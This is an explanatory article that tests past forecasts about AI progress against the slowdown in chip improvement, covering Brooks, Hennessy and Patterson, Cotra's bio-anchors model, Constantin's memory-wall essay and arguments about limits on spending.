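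AI can also hurt other buyers in a different way from the one Thompson and Spanuth described. The companies that make memory for AI chips also make it for phones, cars and game consoles, and in 2025 demand from AI raised memory prices for all of them. Higher memory prices make a new laptop more expensive even if its processor has improved, so its buyer may get less for the same money.

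## Forecasts about AI that relied on the slowdown

Some forecasters expected AI progress to slow along with computer hardware, while others expected specialized chips to bring a new period of fast gains. The pessimists were mostly right about transistors but wrong about AI, because companies spent far more on computing and researchers learned to train models with less of it. One argument for a slowdown in AI is still reasonable, which is that growth in AI computing should slow once companies can no longer multiply their spending.

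### Rodney Brooks and iPod storage

In October 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, criticized seven habits of AI forecasters in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, published in MIT Technology Review. One was assuming that exponential growth will continue. Brooks wrote that Moore's law was ending because chip components now held so few electrons that quantum effects were starting to dominate.

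Brooks's example was the iPod, Apple's music player. For $400 or less, a buyer got 10 gigabytes of storage in 2002 and 160 in 2007. Brooks used to extrapolate this growth a few years ahead for his laboratory's sponsors. If it had continued to 2017, a buyer would have got 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone that year had 256.

The gap is real, though smaller than Brooks says. Storage in his table doubled four times in five years, but he extrapolated as if it had doubled every year. He also compared the 2007 iPod, which contained a small hard disk, with iPhones, which use flash memory chips. Flash then cost much more per gigabyte. The table compares the top iPhone's storage with the iPod trend at its true rate.

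| Year | Top iPhone (gigabytes) | iPod trend (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 8 | 160 |
| 2017 | 256 | 41,000 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 3.5 million |

The iPhone's maximum storage doubled every two years during the decade in which Brooks thought exponential growth had collapsed, and has doubled about every 2.7 years since. But the hard-disk iPod, which Apple discontinued in 2014, never exceeded 160 gigabytes.

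Brooks said that exponential growth ends when it reaches a physical limit or when nobody has an economic reason to continue it. The iPod is a good example of the second case, since 160 gigabytes was enough for almost anyone's music. But the same reasoning gave no cause to expect growth in AI computing to end early. AI companies found that their models kept improving as they used more computation to train them, so they kept buying more.

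Brooks concluded that the success of deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, had been 30 years in the making and was "an isolated event". He thought more such events might come, but that no law governed how often. He also described how little the systems of 2017 understood. A program that could label a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee.

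By late 2026, general-purpose AI systems answer such questions easily, finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved well-known open problems in mathematics. Progress has also been getting faster. The best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before.

Brooks could reply that the speedup was another isolated event, since it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But if every advance counts as a separate event, his claim is consistent with almost any pattern of progress, and readers in 2017 could not have learned from it that large advances would follow one another within a few years.

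### Specialized chips and a new golden age

In a 2019 article, Hennessy and Patterson predicted that the same slowdown would lead to a "new golden age" for chip design, with gains as fast as those of the 1980s and 1990s. They expected designers to turn to chips built for one kind of work, since there was little room left to improve general-purpose processors.

Part of their case was about memory. Reading from even a small cache uses about 200 times as much energy as adding two 32-bit whole numbers, and caches often use half of a processor's energy. A general-purpose processor needs caches because programmers can't always predict which data a program will use next. They do know the order in which a neural network uses its data, so they can schedule each transfer in advance and the chip can do without most of the caching hardware.

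Their example was Google's first TPU, which the company had used since 2015 to run trained neural networks. The chip has a grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic units, so it can do 65,536 multiplications and additions per clock cycle, about 100 times as many as a single CPU core. Google had aimed for a tenfold improvement. On a weighted average of six common tasks, the TPU was 29 times as fast as a CPU and did more than 80 times as much work for the same energy.

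Under Thompson and Spanuth's formula, a general-purpose processor would take about eight years to make up a 29-fold difference if it improved 52 percent a year, and 39 years if it improved 9 percent a year.

The prediction about speed has largely come true for AI. If gains from shorter number formats and new circuits are included, AI chips have sped up by about 60 percent a year since 2015, slightly faster than CPUs did in the earlier golden age. Google's chips have also become a large business. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That was 65 percent more than the quarter before, and because the newer chips are more powerful, the combined capacity of those shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

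Hennessy and Patterson also expected a "Cambrian explosion" of new designs, but this forecast has been less accurate. Dozens of startups were working on AI chips in 2019, when Hennessy and Patterson said it was too early to tell which designs would win. Nvidia and Google, both already established by then, came to supply most of the world's AI computing capacity.

The article described another source of speed that needs no better chip. A program that multiplies two tables of numbers runs 47 times as fast in the language C as in Python, a popular programming language. Spreading the work over many cores, arranging the data to suit the caches and using instructions that handle 16 numbers at once raise the speedup to more than 62,000 times. Hennessy and Patterson admitted that this small example exaggerates the usual gap, but they thought many programs could become 100 to 1,000 times as fast.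 A forecast that counts only hardware leaves out the gains that programmers and researchers can make this way.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast

Forecasters had long used the growth of computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs and when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, both predicted the late 2020s.

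A forecast based only on the price of computing is very sensitive to a slowdown. A thousandfold gain in computing per dollar takes 12 years at the old pace of a tenfold gain every four years, but 30 to 48 years at the pace AI Impacts found for GPUs between 2011 and 2017.

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra for a new estimate, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*. Cotra's report used more than hardware prices. It forecast "effective compute", the number of operations available to train a model multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use them. Its yearly growth factor is

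g = s × h × a,

where s is growth in spending, h is growth in operations per dollar and a is algorithmic progress, the improvement in training methods. If a human-level system needs R times as much effective compute as is available today, and g stays constant, it will arrive in

T = log R / log g years.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology. Some started from the computation a human brain performs, and one added up the activity of all animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted the guesses by plausibility and arrived at a median date in the early 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her estimate to 2040.

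In 2025 John Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 to check the inputs of a later model that Tom Davidson had built on Cotra's. Alexander applied the results to Cotra's forecast in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The table gives the yearly growth factors he reports. The forecast for physical computation is calculated from the other two.

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
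| Physical computation for training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and hardware prices. Part of the remaining error in physical computation arose because companies ran training for longer, which neither model included. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the total error.

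That division may slightly understate the error in the forecasts of hardware and spending. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while Alexander's comparison used 3.6-fold. With the higher figure, algorithmic progress is still the larger source of error, but it accounts for only about three-fifths of the total.

### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was too low

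Cotra had warned readers that, of the four main parts of her model, algorithmic progress was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about".

She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that recognize objects in photos. They measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, a well-known neural network from 2012. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less than AlexNet had. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, which gives *a* = 1.7.

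Cotra then lowered her estimate of the rate further, from 1.7 to about 1.3, for two reasons. Researchers had worked directly on this narrow test for years, whereas nobody could yet test improvements on a human-level system. Such a system might also need progress on several separate problems, such as language, vision and movement. These were reasonable arguments, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. On a logarithmic scale, it explains about 30 percent of her error in algorithmic progress, and the rest came from the study itself.

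Alexander thinks the study measured too easy a task. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on whether the task is easy or hard. By 2019 researchers had made most of the obvious improvements on AlexNet's task, but many remained to be made on the most advanced language models.

The figure of 3 times a year has decent support, though it is much less certain than a benchmark score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues got about 3 times a year from the falling prices of openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated about 4 times a year but called this a guess.

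### How much hardware mattered to the forecast

The blogger Nostalgebraist, an early critic, argued that Cotra's complicated model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If so, a slowdown in hardware should have ruined the forecast. The growth factors allow a rough test of this. Alexander writes that reaching human-level AI would take about a trillion times more effective compute, or twelve orders of magnitude, and the table shows how long that increase takes at different constant growth rates.

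| Assumption | Growth per year | Years for a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs as forecast | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Only physical computation corrected | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Actual growth | 10.7 times | 12 |
| Actual growth, but no gain in operations per dollar | 7.6 times | 14 |

The last row divides actual growth by 1.4, roughly the yearly gain in training computation per dollar. If that gain had stopped in 2020 while spending kept growing as it did, a trillionfold increase would take two years longer. Using the wrong rate of algorithmic progress changes the answer by several times those two years. Nostalgebraist was therefore wrong about the importance of Moore's law, although he also pointed out that Cotra had barely researched another input, algorithmic progress.

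The calculation leaves out the possibility that companies spent so much on AI partly because each dollar bought more computation every year. The constant rates are only for comparison, since no company can multiply its spending at today's pace for twelve years. Once spending levels off, chips will account for a larger share of the remaining growth.

### Whether the method was at fault

Alexander argues that Cotra's method was sound and that the forecast would have looked remarkably good if one input had not been badly estimated. Other critics reply that the method could not have produced a reliable date with any inputs.

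The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that calculations about brains or evolution could not show how much computation human-level AI would need. He also expected researchers to discover a new approach that would make those calculations irrelevant, as the airplane did for earlier limits on flight. He concluded that human-level AI would probably come well before 2050, either because deep learning worked sooner than Cotra expected or because something replaced it.

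People disagree about whether such a new approach has appeared. Alexander says it has not, because models have continued to improve predictably with more effective compute. Critics point to reasoning models, which do better when they use more computation to answer a question. This technique improved AI without a matching increase in training, and Cotra's model did not include it. Defenders answer that the gain is real but small compared with the many orders of magnitude that training has added, and that very long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

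The critics also object to averaging the guesses based on biology. Averaging helps when each guess is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the guesses have little to do with the answer. It is hard to see why the brain activity of ancient worms should determine the cost of training a machine. Alexander replies that the extreme guesses cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, based on the human brain, hardly changes the result. That answers the objection about worms, but it doesn't show that the human brain is a good guide to that cost.

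Crox's own recalculation gives the critics some support. Putting Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model moved the predicted date of human-level AI from 2040 to late 2034, not to 2030 as Alexander writes. Crox got to about 2030 by also lowering the amount of effective compute needed for full automation, from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². He reasoned that the systems of 2024 could already automate a few percent of AI research tasks, so the distance left must be shorter than Davidson thought, but he admitted that this share was hard to establish from evidence. Measured growth therefore accounts for only about half of the shift from 2040 to 2030, and the rest comes from a new guess about a quantity that Yudkowsky said nobody could estimate.

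A less sweeping criticism came from Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research, who also guessed correctly that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra expected. He thought her model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. A range of 1.3 to 3 for algorithmic progress would have made early dates look much more plausible and helped readers see which input to research first.

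Nobody can judge Cotra's date for human-level AI until such AI arrives or the 2050s pass without it. Her inputs are easier to judge, and they show that slow progress in processors was not why the forecast was too late.

### Transistor limits and the memory wall

In *The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 essay for Asterisk magazine, Constantin argued more directly that the end of Moore's law could limit AI. She examined what determines how much computation a company can use to train a model. The largest models already took months to train, so she expected little more from training time. The peak speed of chips had depended on smaller transistors, and two limits seemed likely to stop transistors from shrinking by about 2030. Heat would make very small transistors switch on and off at random, and light could not print much finer patterns. The cost of a transistor had stopped falling in 2011.

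She expected other improvements to make up for some of this. Stacking transistors in layers might raise their density tenfold by 2030, and specialized chips might bring a further gain of up to tenfold. But she thought memory was a tighter limit. Over 20 years the peak speed of processors had grown 90,000-fold, while the bandwidth of ordinary memory had grown only 30-fold. Moving data already took up about two and a half months of a six-month training run. If memory improved no faster than before, she calculated, training computation could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which she wrote "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040."

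These limits are stricter than her assumptions require. She allowed the time spent moving data to double, but the 3-fold and 17-fold limits roughly match the growth in bandwidth alone. Including the doubling raises them to about 6-fold and 35-fold.

Companies passed both versions of the 2030 limit within about two years. By Constantin's figures, GPT-4 took between 2 and 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 11 to 28 times as many. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, though a product's name is little evidence of how much computation went into it.

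Her observation about memory held up well. Growth of 30-fold in 20 years is 18.5 percent a year, and Epoch AI finds that the memory bandwidth of AI chips grows 19 percent a year. But a data center's total bandwidth can grow faster than that, because every AI chip comes with its own memory, and a company that buys ten times as many chips gets ten times the bandwidth. Programmers can also load part of a model once and use it on many pieces of text before loading the next part, which lets arithmetic grow faster than data transfers.

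Constantin mentioned several such remedies herself. One method, FlashAttention, had tripled the training speed of the older model GPT-2 by using memory less often. Another had made training eight times as fast for a model of similar size by not storing the same data on many processors. She thought training computation might grow 100-fold to 1,000-fold by 2030 if such remedies loosened the memory limit tenfold or more. Events have been much closer to that scenario than to the memory wall.

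She was also right that transistors were approaching physical limits, and transistor density has grown much more slowly since 2020. Yet the amount of arithmetic AI chips can do per dollar has kept rising. Slower growth in density is a reason to expect smaller gains from future chips, but it was little help in predicting how many chips companies would buy.

### When spending can no longer multiply

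The strongest current argument for a slowdown is that rising spending has driven most of the growth and may not be able to continue for long. Ryan Carey made an early version of this argument after a 2018 OpenAI analysis found that the computation used in the largest AI projects was doubling every 3.5 months. As *On AI and Compute* recounts, he pointed out that the computation a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly. He argued that companies were mostly spending more, and that soon even Google and Amazon would be unable to keep up.

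Carey was right that the pace could not last. Doubling every 3.5 months is almost 11-fold growth a year, and since 2020 the rate for frontier language models has been about fivefold, which is still very fast. Spending could keep multiplying for many years after 2018 because the largest projects then cost a tiny share of the big technology companies' budgets.

Annual investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion, which leaves much less room for growth than before. Several forecasters therefore expect growth in training computation to slow between about 2028 and the early 2030s, unless AI revenue becomes large enough to pay for much larger investments.

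The next table shows how this could affect effective compute. It starts from recent growth of 3.5-fold a year in spending on a frontier training run, 1.4-fold in computation per dollar and 3-fold in algorithmic progress. "Half pace" means that algorithmic progress continues at half its recent rate on a logarithmic scale, or 1.7-fold a year.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Years for a thousandfold gain |
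|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | 15 times | 2.6 |
| Spending stays flat | 4.2 times | 4.8 |
| Spending flat, algorithms at half pace | 2.4 times | 7.8 |
| Spending flat, algorithms at half pace, no gain per dollar | 1.7 times | 13 |

Flat spending alone would nearly double the time needed for a given gain. The larger danger is that the other inputs would slow down too. Researchers need computation to test new training methods, so slower growth in its supply could slow algorithmic progress. Chip makers need growing research budgets to keep improving their chips, and those budgets might stop growing if sales to AI companies stopped growing.

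Training data may be another constraint. Mixture-of-experts models save computation by using only part of the network for each piece of text, but they need more text to make the best use of a given amount of computation. According to Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, a model that uses an eighth of its network at a time needs about three times as much text for each active parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) as one that uses all of it, and a model that uses a thirty-second needs about six times as much. Nesov also considers whether reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers, might only make it more reliable at things it could already do once in several hundred attempts. So far, AI systems have improved faster since companies began to rely on this training, which is some evidence against a tight limit.

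The main argument against an early slowdown is that AI may fund and speed up its own development. If AI systems earn enough, companies can afford investments that look impossible today. If the systems also do more of the research, algorithms could improve faster even while the supply of chips grows slowly. Forecasts of a slowdown usually assume this won't happen on a large scale, which is a less safe assumption now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research.

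The slowdown had not begun by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in June that the record for computing capacity in a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Because companies plan and pay for data centers years ahead, growth in 2026 is only weak evidence about growth in 2029.

Even in this argument, the slower fall in the price of computing matters only modestly. If spending stayed flat, algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, and computing power per dollar still grew tenfold every four years, as it did before the slowdown, effective compute would grow 5.3-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. A thousandfold gain would take 4.1 years instead of 4.8.
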